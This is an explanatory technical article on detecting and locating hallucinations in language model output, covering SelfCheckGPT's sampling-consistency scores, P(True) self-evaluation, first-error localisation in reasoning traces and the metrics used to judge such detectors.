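# Sampling consistency and self-evaluation in hallucination detection, and their use for locating errors

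## Hallucination detectors and the task of locating an error

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its output tends to read fluently whether or not it is true. Researchers call fluent output that is false or unsupported a hallucination, and hallucination detection is the task of identifying it. The most direct method is to compare each statement with an outside source such as an encyclopedia, but many questions have no convenient source. Two simpler families of methods need only the model itself. One samples several responses to the same prompt and measures how much they agree. The other prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true.

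Many sampling-consistency and self-evaluation detectors are answer-level, meaning they give one score to a whole response or to its final answer. That is enough for a one-line answer, but in a forty-line solution a single score can give the reader reason to doubt the solution without showing which line to check. Localisation means identifying the claim, span or step that is wrong, which changes both what a detector has to score and what counts as success.

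### Why one prompt yields different responses

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, it computes a probability Pr(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) for every token v in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token from this distribution, appends it and repeats the process. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates how these probabilities relate to knowledge. After "Lionel Messi is a", the token "footballer" may get a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one, because Messi is likely to have appeared many times in the training text. After "John Smith is a", the distribution may be nearly flat, so whatever profession the software draws is likely to be wrong.

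The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Two candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. Each token affects all the later ones, so two responses to the same prompt can diverge at a single word and reach different answers. Commercial systems often give varying responses even at temperature 0. Willison (2025), relaying work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, says this is mainly because servers process requests in batches whose size changes with the load, and the batch size can affect the results of the arithmetic.

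Free resampling means generating new responses from the original prompt alone. To locate errors, one can also use prefix resampling, in which the model continues from the prompt plus the steps already written.

### Two signals that need no outside source

Sampling consistency methods assume that if a model has learned a fact, its responses will tend to repeat it. Ten responses about Messi's profession should all give "footballer", whereas John Smith may be a carpenter in one response and a lawyer in the next. Manakul and colleagues built SelfCheckGPT on this assumption, scoring each sentence of a response by how well other samples support it. The method measures the stability of the model's output rather than its truth, so it can miss a popular misconception that the model has learned and repeats in every sample.

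Self-evaluation relies instead on the expectation that a model may recognise an answer as wrong when asked about it, even though it has just produced that answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models propose an answer and then measured P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether the proposed answer is correct. They found that larger models were better at this, and took it as a sign that the ability to verify answers was improving faster than the ability to generate them. They also noted that self-evaluation is made harder by models' tendency to find their own samples plausible. In their set-up, a model could not tell its own text from text supplied by someone else, so P(True) is a general judgement of truth applied to the model's own answer.

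### Access to the model, and the cheap comparison

The methods a user can run depend on how much of the model the user can see. Black-box access provides only the text of the responses. Grey-box access adds the probabilities of the output tokens. White-box access also includes the model's internal states, which are the numbers its layers compute to produce those probabilities. Manakul and colleagues use these definitions, but *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods that read token probabilities, including P(True), as white-box.

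Grey-box access to commercial models has become patchy. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer reproduces an error message that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, but still obtained some from GPT-5.1. Some black-box controls have also been removed. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports. For Claude Fable 5, LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* also lists prefilling, which means writing the opening of the model's message for it, as unsupported. A user can still send one prompt twenty times, but cannot choose how varied the responses will be, and has to paste earlier steps into the prompt as ordinary text to resample from them.

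Where token probabilities are available they provide the usual cheap comparison for any new detector, since they come with the response and need no further sampling. For a sentence of n tokens with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, two scores are common:

- the average negative log-probability, −(1/n) Σⱼ log pⱼ
- the maximum, maxⱼ (−log pⱼ), which depends only on the least likely token

Token entropy depends on the probabilities of the alternative tokens as well as that of the sampled token. At each position it is H = −Σ p(w) log p(w), summed over every token w in the vocabulary, and the sentence's score is again the average or maximum over positions. With natural logarithms, four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39, while one token with probability 0.97 and three with probability 0.01 each give 0.17.

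However, a correct token can have low probability when there are many good ways to say the same thing. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model was tracking football players as they swapped positions. The model wrote that Claire was now left midfielder when she was right midfielder, and the wrong word "left" had a probability of 0.773. Later it opened a sentence with "At the end of the match", and "At" had a probability of only 0.252, because "After" and "Now" would have done nearly as well. A detector that flags the least probable tokens first would therefore flag "At" before "left". Semantic entropy, a later refinement of sampling consistency, deals with part of this problem by grouping answers that share a meaning.

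### What a detector can score

The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1868 and won two Nobel Prizes" is wrong, but only one of its three claims is false, the year of birth (she was born in 1867). The smallest useful unit for locating an error is the entity, a single name, date or number, and here the faulty entity is "1868". A single label for a larger unit can hide a mixture of true and false content. Manakul and colleagues labelled 1,908 sentences from encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3 and put 33.1% in a middle category for sentences that were on topic but partly non-factual.

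Reasoning requires another unit, the step. A trace is the written sequence of steps that leads to an answer, and a step-level predictor scores each step. There is no agreed way to divide a trace into steps. Wen and colleagues treat every sentence as a step, while Liu and colleagues treat each sub-question and its intermediate result as one. Token scores must then be combined into step scores. In Wen and colleagues' tests of negative log-probability, the maximum over a step's tokens located errors more often than the mean did for all three models on both mathematics and logic problems. A plausible reason is that a single wrong word can make a step wrong, and averaging dilutes that word's score.

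A step also differs from a claim in a biography in that its correctness depends on earlier steps. If line three of a calculation contains an error, line four may follow correctly from it and still be false. Someone repairing the solution has to find the error in line three, so most work on localisation looks for the first error, meaning the earliest step that is wrong.

### The localisation task

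Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, set the task out formally. A trace consists of steps s₁, …, sₘ. Each step has a label yₜ, which is 0 if the step is correct and 1 if it is not. The first error is

τ = min{t : yₜ = 1},

with τ = ∞ if the trace contains no error. *ARCHER* (2026) applies the same definition to agents, systems in which a model calls tools as well as writing text, so that a missing tool call or a wrong input can be the first error.

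The predictor produces scores p₁, …, pₘ, higher meaning more suspect, and a rule turns them into a prediction. Alvarez and Baheri use the first score to reach a threshold θ:

τ̂ = min{t : pₜ ≥ θ},

with "no error" as the output if no score gets that far. The alternative is to name the step with the highest score. A threshold has to suit all traces at once, so scores must be comparable from one question to the next, and every correct step before the error is a further chance of a false alarm. Picking the highest score requires only a sensible ranking within one trace, but it names a step even when nothing is wrong. Wen and colleagues therefore suggest two stages: an answer-level detector first picks out doubtful responses, and a step-level ranking then shows where to look in them.

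Experimenters also have to decide what to do with the steps after τ. Alvarez and Baheri count them all as incorrect, on the grounds that they build on a corrupted state even if they look plausible. *InfoDensity* (2026) keeps the first incorrect step of each faulty trace and excludes the rest. This choice can considerably change a detector's measured quality.

### Measuring success

The most common measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random wrong item above a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC-PR is the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of flagged items that are wrong) against recall (the share of wrong items that the detector flags) as the threshold changes. Its chance level equals the share of items in the class being detected, so an AUC-PR means little without that share. In Manakul and colleagues' data, 72.96% of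 sentences were non-factual, so random scores would give an AUC-PR of 72.96; average token probability reached 83.21. Liu and colleagues scored steps in grade-school mathematics and measured an AUC-PR of 0.70 for P(True) with one model, but the AUROC for the same scores was 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Calibration is a separate property. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a 70% chance of being right, about 70% are right. Kadavath and colleagues measure miscalibration with expected calibration error. They sort predictions into ten bins of equal size and average the gap between stated probability and observed frequency. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. Halving every score would leave AUROC unchanged, but a fixed threshold of 0.5 would then miss most of what it used to catch.

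Two further measures deal with location. First-error accuracy is the share of traces for which τ̂ = τ. Coverage is less strict. Wen and colleagues take the 10% or 20% of steps that a method ranks as most suspect and check whether the first error is among them. Random flagging would include the first error about 10% or 20% of the time, and somewhat more often in traces of fewer than ten steps, where a single flagged step is more than a tenth of the trace.

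A detector can do well on AUROC and still fail to locate an error. For example, a ten-step trace might go wrong at step 6, with all later steps also counted as wrong.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label yₜ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score pₜ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

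The wrong step has the higher score in 24 of the 25 pairs of one wrong and one right step, so the AUROC is 0.96. Yet the first step above a threshold of 0.5 is step 3, and the first above a threshold of 0.6 is step 7. No threshold makes step 6 the first step above it, because step 3 comes earlier and scores higher. Step 10 has the highest score, and steps 9 and 10 make up the top 20%. Over a test set of such traces, first-error accuracy and coverage would both be zero. The high AUROC comes mostly from steps 7 to 10, which are easy to tell apart from correct steps but useless for finding the first error. Excluding those four steps, as *InfoDensity* does, lowers the AUROC to 0.80.

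Something similar happens with real detectors. Alvarez and Baheri compared token entropy with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states, on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the errors. The probe had the higher AUROC (67.8 against 57.1, on a scale of 100) but the lower first-error accuracy (24.4% against 46.3%). First-error accuracy also depends on how many error-free traces a test includes, because a detector that rarely reaches its threshold is marked correct on nearly all of them.

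First-error accuracy should also be compared with a trivial baseline. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) contains 116 records of AI agents making at least one error in scientific work, and in 68.1% of them the first error occurs at the first step. A method that always picks the first step would therefore score 68.1%, while random guessing would score about 7%. This pattern is partly due to the test's design, in which the first substantive action is usually a tool call.

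Coverage figures can mislead when they count different things. *OSCAR* (2026) reports that the 20% most uncertain positions included 67.3% of all hallucinated positions in one model's output. Wen and colleagues use a stricter standard, counting only the first wrong step. The top 10% by maximum negative log-probability included that step in 15% to 27% of faulty responses, depending on the model and the task. They also tested a sampling method that checks whether each sentence recurs in other responses. It was the best detector they tested on claims in celebrity biographies, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.89. On mathematics and logic, its top 10% included the first error in only 15% to 31% of responses. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method also flagging sentences that come after the first wrong one.

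## SelfCheckGPT: comparing a passage with other samples

Manakul and colleagues built SelfCheckGPT for models such as ChatGPT, which returned text without token probabilities. It scores each sentence separately, so it can show a reader which ones to look up first. It compares each sentence with whole responses that the model wrote independently, which suits a biography better than a chain of reasoning.

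### The procedure and its five scores

The model first writes a main response with sentences r₁, r₂ and so on. It then answers the same prompt N more times, which produces N samples. This is free resampling, because the main response is not in the prompt. A comparison method checks each sentence rᵢ against every sample, and the sentence's score is the average of the results. In most versions the score runs from 0 (well supported) to 1 (probably hallucinated). The samples can give the facts in a different order, so the last line of a sample can support a birthplace given in the first line of the main response.

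Manakul and colleagues tried five comparison methods. One uses BERTScore, which measures how similar two sentences are by matching their words through the numerical representations that a language model gives them. If B is the BERTScore and sₙₖ is sentence k of sample n, then

BERT(i) = 1 − (1/N) Σₙ maxₖ B(rᵢ, sₙₖ).

Taking the maximum matches each sentence with the most similar sentence in each sample. Two sentences that differ only in a year still score as very similar, so this measure can easily miss a small factual error.

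The question-answering version turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions. A second system answers each question from the main response and then from each sample. If m samples lead to the same answer as the main response and d lead to a different one, the simplest score is d/(m + d). The version in the main results uses Bayes' theorem instead. It assumes that true and false sentences are equally common, that a true sentence produces a matching answer 80% of the time, and that a false one produces a mismatch 80% of the time. The probability that the sentence is false is then

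QA(i) = 4ᵈ / (4ᵐ + 4ᵈ),

averaged over the questions. With 12 matches and 8 mismatches the simple score is 0.40, but the Bayesian score is only 0.004, because the formula treats every sample as independent evidence. Manakul and colleagues also weighted each answer by the probability that the text could answer the question at all. Without that weighting, the Bayesian version did slightly worse than simple counting.

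The n-gram version uses the samples to train a very small language model. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and in the simplest case, the unigram, the model only counts how often each token occurs in the samples and the main response together. If p̃ⱼ is the resulting frequency of token j in the sentence, the score is either the average of −log p̃ⱼ or its maximum:

Unigram(i) = maxⱼ (−log p̃ⱼ).

For example, a main response and twenty samples of 185 tokens each contain 3,885 tokens in total. A surname that occurs once in every text has a frequency of 21/3,885 and a score of 5.2. A surname that occurs only once, in the main response, has a frequency of 1/3,885 and a score of 8.3. Unlike the other four scores, this one can exceed 1.

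An NLI model (NLI stands for natural language inference) classifies whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Here the sample is the first text and the sentence is the second. If the classifier gives probability eₙ to entailment and cₙ to contradiction for sample n, then

NLI(i) = (1/N) Σₙ cₙ / (eₙ + cₙ).

The formula leaves out the neutral class. Suppose a sample does not mention the fact, and the classifier gives 0.90 to neutral, 0.08 to contradiction and 0.02 to entailment. That sample still contributes 0.08/0.10 = 0.8, almost as much as a sample that clearly contradicts the fact.

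The fifth version simply asks a language model. The prompt contains one sample as context and one sentence from the main response, and asks whether the context supports the sentence, "Yes or No". A Yes counts as xₙ = 0, a No as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and

Prompt(i) = (1/N) Σₙ xₙ.

If the checking model outputs No for 14 of 20 samples, Yes for 4 and neither for 2, the score is (14 + 0 + 1)/20 = 0.75. In early trials, GPT-3's output was Yes or No 98% of the time.

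The question is whether the sample supports the sentence, so a sample that omits a fact should get a No. A true detail that few samples mention can therefore score as badly as one that the samples contradict. Even so, counting omissions seems better than ignoring them. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared the plain entailment probability, which falls when the neutral probability rises, with a ratio that leaves out the neutral probability. When they scored individual claims, the plain probability did better in all ten combinations of model and dataset.

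### The biography experiment

No suitable dataset existed, so Manakul and colleagues made one. To avoid very obscure topics, they randomly chose 238 people and other subjects from the longest fifth of the test articles in WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies. For each, they prompted GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) with "This is a Wikipedia passage about" and the name, generating the main response at temperature 0 and 20 samples at temperature 1.

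Human annotators then labelled all 1,908 sentences. They marked 516 (27.0%) as accurate and 761 (39.9%) as major inaccuracies, meaning entirely hallucinated. The remaining third were partly false. Two people labelled 201 sentences, and where they disagreed, the worse label was used. Their agreement on whether a sentence was accurate, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect), was 0.748. In the main test, both kinds of inaccuracy count as false.

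The table gives AUC-PR for three detection tasks. The last column gives the correlation between a passage's average score and its average human label. All figures are on a scale of 100.

| Method | False sentences | Major inaccuracies, harder subset | True sentences | Correlation by passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 72.96 | 29.72 | 27.04 | – |
| GPT-3 token probability, average | 83.21 | 38.89 | 53.97 | 57.04 |
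| GPT-3 token probability, least likely token | 87.51 | 35.88 | 50.46 | 57.83 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 81.96 | 45.96 | 44.23 | 58.18 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 84.26 | 40.06 | 48.14 | 61.07 |
| SelfCheckGPT, unigram maximum | 85.63 | 41.04 | 58.47 | 64.71 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.50 | 45.17 | 66.08 | 74.14 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | 93.42 | 53.19 | 67.09 | 78.32 |

In detecting false sentences, prompting scored 93.42 and NLI 92.50, compared with 83.21 for average token probability. A better grey-box score, based on the least likely token in each sentence, reached 87.51. This beats three of the five SelfCheckGPT versions and reduces prompting's lead from about ten points to six.

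These figures also look better than they are because random guessing already scores 72.96, which leaves only 27 points to gain. Prompting gained 76% of those points, using the least likely token gained 54%, and using average probability gained 38%.

This advantage is smaller on the harder subset. Manakul and colleagues left out the 32 passages in which GPT-3 had made up every sentence. In the other 206 passages, with 1,632 sentences, a detector had to find only the major inaccuracies, so partly false sentences counted as negatives. Chance was 29.72 and prompting scored 53.19, which is 33% of the way from chance to a perfect score. Much of the success on the full dataset therefore came from passages that were wrong throughout, where there is nothing to locate. BERTScore, the weakest version on the main test, came second here, possibly because it misses small errors, which does no harm when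 sentences containing them count as negatives.

Manakul and colleagues also tried replacing the missing token probabilities with another model's. They ran GPT-3's passages through LLaMA-30B, an open model, and scored the sentences by its probabilities, with a best result of 80.92. With some other open models, average token probability did worse than chance, scoring 67.70 for OPT-30B. They attribute this to differences in style between models, since a model may give a low probability to ordinary words that it would not have generated itself.

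### Samples, checkers and reference texts

In the original experiment, all versions improved with more samples, but the gains shrank as samples were added. The n-gram version needed the most samples to level off, which makes sense for a method that depends on word counts. With ChatGPT as the checking model, going from 4 to 20 samples raised the passage correlation only from 76.47 to 78.32. Bouchard and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models, with negligible gains beyond five samples.

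The model that checks a passage can be different from the one that wrote it. With 4 samples, GPT-3 checking its own text reached a correlation of 73.11, slightly below ChatGPT's 76.47. The two models gave the same answer on 82% of the 7,632 yes-or-no questions. Weaker models available in 2023, including a smaller GPT-3 and the original LLaMA, could not do the comparison.

That obstacle has since gone, because small models can evidently now decide whether a text supports a sentence. In *Consistency Is the Key*, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) repeated the prompting test on the same biographies with two small open models as checkers. They measured an AUC-PR of 0.92 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.90 with Qwen2.5 7B. In *FactSelfCheck*, Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) used the larger Llama 3.1 70B and got 0.936, almost the same as the original figure. Both reruns used passages written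 by GPT-3, so they show little about how well the method works on text from newer models.

Manakul and colleagues also replaced the twenty samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. This barely changed prompting's score on false sentences, which went from 93.42 to 93.59. It helped more on the harder subset, where prompting rose from 53.19 to 65.26. Prompting's passage correlation also rose, from 78.32 to 85.90. The unigram version got worse, with its correlation falling from 64.71 to 28.67, because a single paragraph is too little text for useful word counts.

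### Why independent facts suit the method

When a model writes several biographies of the same person, each sample can state the same birthplace, employer or prize. The sentences around a fact may change without affecting whether the sample supports it. But in a calculation, another sample may use a different method and never produce the intermediate result being checked, even if that result is correct.

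*SelfCheck-Eval* (2025) compares results on the biographies with results on mathematics problems from the AIME, an American competition for secondary-school students. The passage correlation of the NLI version was 74.14 on the biographies and 5.32 on the mathematics. Its AUC-PR for false sentences was still 87.64 on the mathematics, but the score could barely rank the solutions, so the high AUC-PR probably reflects a large majority of false sentences rather than an ability to detect them. Later experiments on reasoning therefore changed how the samples are drawn.

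A sentence can be too large a unit to check, even when the facts are independent. Sawczyn and colleagues extracted 5,488 facts from the GPT-3 biographies, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and had GPT-4o label them against Wikipedia. They gave each fact the average SelfCheckGPT score of the sentences that contained it. These scores had an AUC-PR of 86.18, compared with 93.41 when a model checked each fact directly against the samples and 65.79 for random scores.

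The finer scores also helped with correcting errors. When GPT-4o revised the biographies without any hints, 23% of the resulting sentences were factual. Giving it a list of the sentences SelfCheckGPT had flagged raised this to 25%, and giving it a list of flagged facts raised it to 31%. Sawczyn and colleagues chose the thresholds for flagging on the same data, so both improvements may be somewhat overstated. More than 60% of the sentences were still false, because GPT-4o had only its own knowledge to draw on.

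### Retests on other text and newer models

The 2023 results came from one model writing almost entirely about people. Sawczyn and colleagues built a second dataset from a wider range of factual questions, again with human labels on the sentences. About a fifth of the sentences were false, so the chance score was 21.70. Prompting scored 46.91 and NLI 32.58, which are 32% and 14% of the way from chance to a perfect score. These results are much closer to those on the harder biography subset than to the main result. Prompting was clearly better than NLI here, although the two had been almost level on the original test.

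Bouchard and colleagues tested five newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 4. Like SelfCheckGPT, they scored each sentence by using an NLI model to check it against ten full, freely generated samples, and they report the best of three scoring formulas for each case. A language model compared the sentences with Wikipedia to decide which were false. The AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.72 on biographies, and between 0.57 and 0.67 on scientific and geographical subjects. These figures are not directly comparable with the AUC-PR from 2023, but the detector's performance is modest. This is probably partly because newer models rarely invent a whole life story, as GPT-3 did, so their errors are smaller and more scattered. Splitting the sentences into claims raised the AUROC to between 0.67 and 0.79.

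In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detectors, including SelfCheckGPT, on 17 datasets ranging from quiz questions to summaries, code and mathematics. Each detector gave one score to the whole response, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the response was hallucinated by comparing it with reference answers. The sampling methods used five samples at temperature 1. The table compares SelfCheckGPT's NLI version with perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability and so ranks responses exactly as that average does. TriviaQA contains short factual quiz questions, and TheoremQA contains science problems that require applying a theorem. The figures are AUROCs on a scale of 100.

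| Model | NLI, all datasets | Perplexity, all datasets | NLI, TriviaQA | Perplexity, TriviaQA | NLI, TheoremQA | Perplexity, TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.86 | 66.35 | 84.52 | 83.10 | 55.82 | 51.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.59 | 73.19 | 92.01 | 91.04 | 52.55 | 64.48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.48 | 64.84 | 83.57 | 75.72 | 52.99 | 64.79 |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.21 | 68.55 | 82.57 | 77.96 | 50.49 | 55.33 |

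SelfCheckGPT beat perplexity for all four models on TriviaQA, where an answer is a single fact. Across all datasets, it did worse than perplexity for three of the four models. It was close to useless on TheoremQA. Li and colleagues use the test set to choose the direction of each detector's scores, and none of their AUROCs is below 50, so a value of 50 to 55 is about as low as their procedure can produce. They also ran Llama 3.3 70B on seven of the datasets, and perplexity did better than SelfCheckGPT on six of them. The strong results of 2023 therefore seem to depend more on the kind of text than on the size of the model.

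### The 2026 audit of detector rankings

Developers usually quantise small models that run on a phone or laptop, storing each parameter with fewer bits to save memory, but the published comparisons mostly used larger models at full precision. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four detectors on 4-bit versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B. Each model answered 200 TriviaQA questions, with five samples per question. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference or shared enough of its words.

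| Detector | AUROC, Llama 3.2 3B | AUROC, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the samples | 0.836 | 0.873 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| Token probability margin | 0.718 | 0.887 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 | 0.892 |

The ranking of detectors is almost reversed between the two models, with a rank correlation of −0.80. Semantic entropy was last for Llama and first for Qwen. Mittal and Mittal conclude that a ranking published for one model may not hold for another, and that developers should test detectors on the model they intend to use.

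That advice is sensible, but the reversal is weak evidence. Llama answered only 12 of the 200 questions correctly and Qwen only 5, so each AUROC depends on how a detector ranked those few answers. SelfCheckGPT's 95% confidence interval is 0.543 to 0.883 on Llama and 0.720 to 0.960 on Qwen, and the four detectors' intervals overlap for each model. With only four detectors, two unrelated orders would have a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six.

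The audit's other main result is that there was no statistically significant difference between simple word overlap and the two methods that use an NLI model. The word-overlap baseline compares the main answer with the same five samples, although Mittal and Mittal say at one point that it needs no sampling. It therefore avoids only the NLI comparisons. Skipping them is reasonable for one-line answers, since two samples that agree will often use the same words.

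A second test in the audit failed for a different reason. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, all four detectors had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.59. The automatic labelling marked about 60% of the answers as correct, while published accuracy for models of this size is below 30%. If many of the labels are wrong, even a good detector will score close to chance.

### Cost and single-pass rivals

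Sampling is expensive, and prompting adds to the expense. Checking the original dataset's 1,908 sentences against 20 samples each required 38,160 yes-or-no questions. Manakul and colleagues estimated the cost at about $200 with GPT-3 and $20 with ChatGPT at the prices of the time. They suggested the NLI version as more practical because it does nearly as well with a much smaller model.

For short answers, generating the samples takes most of SelfCheckGPT's time. Li and colleagues timed their detectors on Llama 3.2 3B, with up to 100 examples from each of four datasets. SelfCheckGPT's NLI version took 441 seconds per 100 examples and perplexity took 4.5, with average AUROCs of 77.0 and 77.3. A detector that compared only the wording of the five samples took 435 seconds, so the NLI comparisons added about six seconds. The hundredfold gap is somewhat misleading, because perplexity's 4.5 seconds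 cannot include generating the original answer. If that takes as long as one sample, about 87 seconds per 100 examples, then answering and checking together take about six times as long with SelfCheckGPT as with perplexity.

A cheaper rival needs only the first word of the answer. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, take the 100 most likely candidates for the first meaningful token, rescale their probabilities to add up to one, and compute the entropy H. Their confidence score is

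φ = 1 − H / log 100.

If the model gives one token a probability of 1 as the first token, φ is 1. If it splits the probability evenly between two tokens, H is 0.69 and φ is 0.85. If it splits the probability evenly among 100 tokens, φ is 0.

On 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, two sets of short factual questions, and with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the first-token score had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for the share of ten samples that had the same meaning as the main answer. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so the two methods are best regarded as about equal. But the first-token score requires only one response, while agreement between samples requires eleven. Combining the two scores raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, which suggests that they mostly measure the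 same uncertainty. Ten samples give a rough estimate of how the model's probability is spread over possible answers, and for a one-line answer much of that spread is already visible at the first token.

Gabriel and Wang did not test SelfCheckGPT itself, and their shortcut does not extend to its original task. The first token of a biography is usually part of the subject's name, so its probability does not indicate whether a date in the sixth sentence is right. The score also requires token probabilities, so it cannot be used on the models SelfCheckGPT was designed to check, which return only text.

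## P(True): asking the model whether its answer is correct

SelfCheckGPT has to generate several more responses to check one. Kadavath and colleagues tested a method that asks the model only one further question, whether its answer is correct.

### The prompt and the probability

The first experiments used multiple-choice tests, on which large models were well calibrated as long as the prompt listed the options with letters and the model only had to pick a letter. A letter is a single token, but if the model had to write out the answer, its probability would be split between different wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington".

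Multiple choice only tests whether a model prefers one option to the others. To find out whether it could reject every option, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last one with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Asking about one answer at a time worked much better. The prompt looks like this:

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
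Proposed Answer: Sydney
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The software reads the probabilities that the model gives to the two options as the next piece of text, so it does not need to sample a reply. If "(A)" has probability 0.36 and "(B)" has 0.54, rescaling them to sum to one gives P(True) = 0.36/0.90 = 0.40. Some later versions use the words True and False instead of letters. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several spellings of each word, because "True", "TRUE" and "True" with a leading space are different tokens.

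A second version combines self-evaluation with sampling. The model generates five answers at temperature 1, and the prompt lists all five before asking whether a particular one is correct. In an example about the third president of the United States, the list contains Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the prompt asks about Monroe. The list therefore shows the model that Jefferson came up more often. SelfCheckGPT uses a fixed formula to turn agreement into a score, whereas here the model determines how much agreement counts.

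### The 2022 experiments

Kadavath and colleagues used four models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. These were base models, which learn only to predict text and have no later training as chat assistants. There were six kinds of task:

- trivia questions (TriviaQA)
- filling in the missing last word of a passage (Lambada)
- arithmetic
- grade-school word problems with written reasoning (GSM8K)
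- writing short Python functions (HumanEval)
- completing Python functions taken from GitHub

The main P(True) results cover the first five.

Zero-shot (without worked examples from the task), P(True) was usually close to 50%. The largest model still tended to give correct answers higher values than wrong ones, so the values were useful for ranking answers but not as probabilities. Suppose a model gives 0.52 to every correct answer and 0.48 to every wrong one. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), is 0.48² = 0.23. Lower is better, so this is hardly an improvement on the 0.25 for a constant 50%.

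Adding twenty worked examples improved calibration considerably but AUROC much less. This is plausible, since examples can show the model how often answers to such questions are right without adding any knowledge about the question being asked. However, Kadavath and colleagues took the examples from the test set, so a user who wants the same calibration needs labelled answers to very similar questions.

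Showing the model its other samples significantly improved results on all the short-answer tasks, but helped less with code and word problems. One-word answers are easy to compare, but two correct programs can have hardly a line in common. The same difficulty arose in a separate experiment, where Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers per question and used the entropy of the answer distribution to predict which questions the model would get wrong. On HumanEval, this worked less well for larger models, because they wrote many different correct programs.

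As a practical test, Kadavath and colleagues kept only the answers with P(True) above 0.5. These were correct much more often than the model's answers overall, and the gap grew with model size. Brier scores are a less reliable guide to the effect of size, because the smallest models got almost every coding problem wrong and could score well by giving every answer a P(True) near zero.

### Why a model's own answers are hard to judge

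When Kadavath and colleagues tried the True/False prompt on multiple-choice questions, the wrong answers were randomly chosen options, many of them probably easy to dismiss. Answers sampled from the model are harder for it to judge, because it gave them enough probability to generate them. Any gap in knowledge that led to an error is still there when the model judges the answer. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that sampled answers lie close to the model's boundary between valid and invalid, or that the model is overconfident about them.

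They also had models of each size judge answers from models of other sizes. Answers from smaller models were easier for every judge to classify, and larger judges did better even on their own answers. This supports the idea that plausible errors are harder to catch, but it does not show that models favour their own text, because small models also make cruder mistakes.

### P(IK): predicting success before answering

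P(True) requires a proposed answer, but Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They added a value head, a small output layer that turns the model's internal state at a token into a probability. For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were correct, for example, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled as known and 10 labelled as unknown. They fine-tuned the whole model together with the head.

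The table gives AUROCs for the 52-billion-parameter model. A question counts as known if more than half of the model's sampled answers are correct.

| Task | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on all the tasks listed except GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions from GitHub | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

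Training on trivia alone generalized well to arithmetic but only weakly to GSM8K. Calibration generalized less well than ranking. On Lambada, for example, the trivia-trained model gave low values to almost everything.

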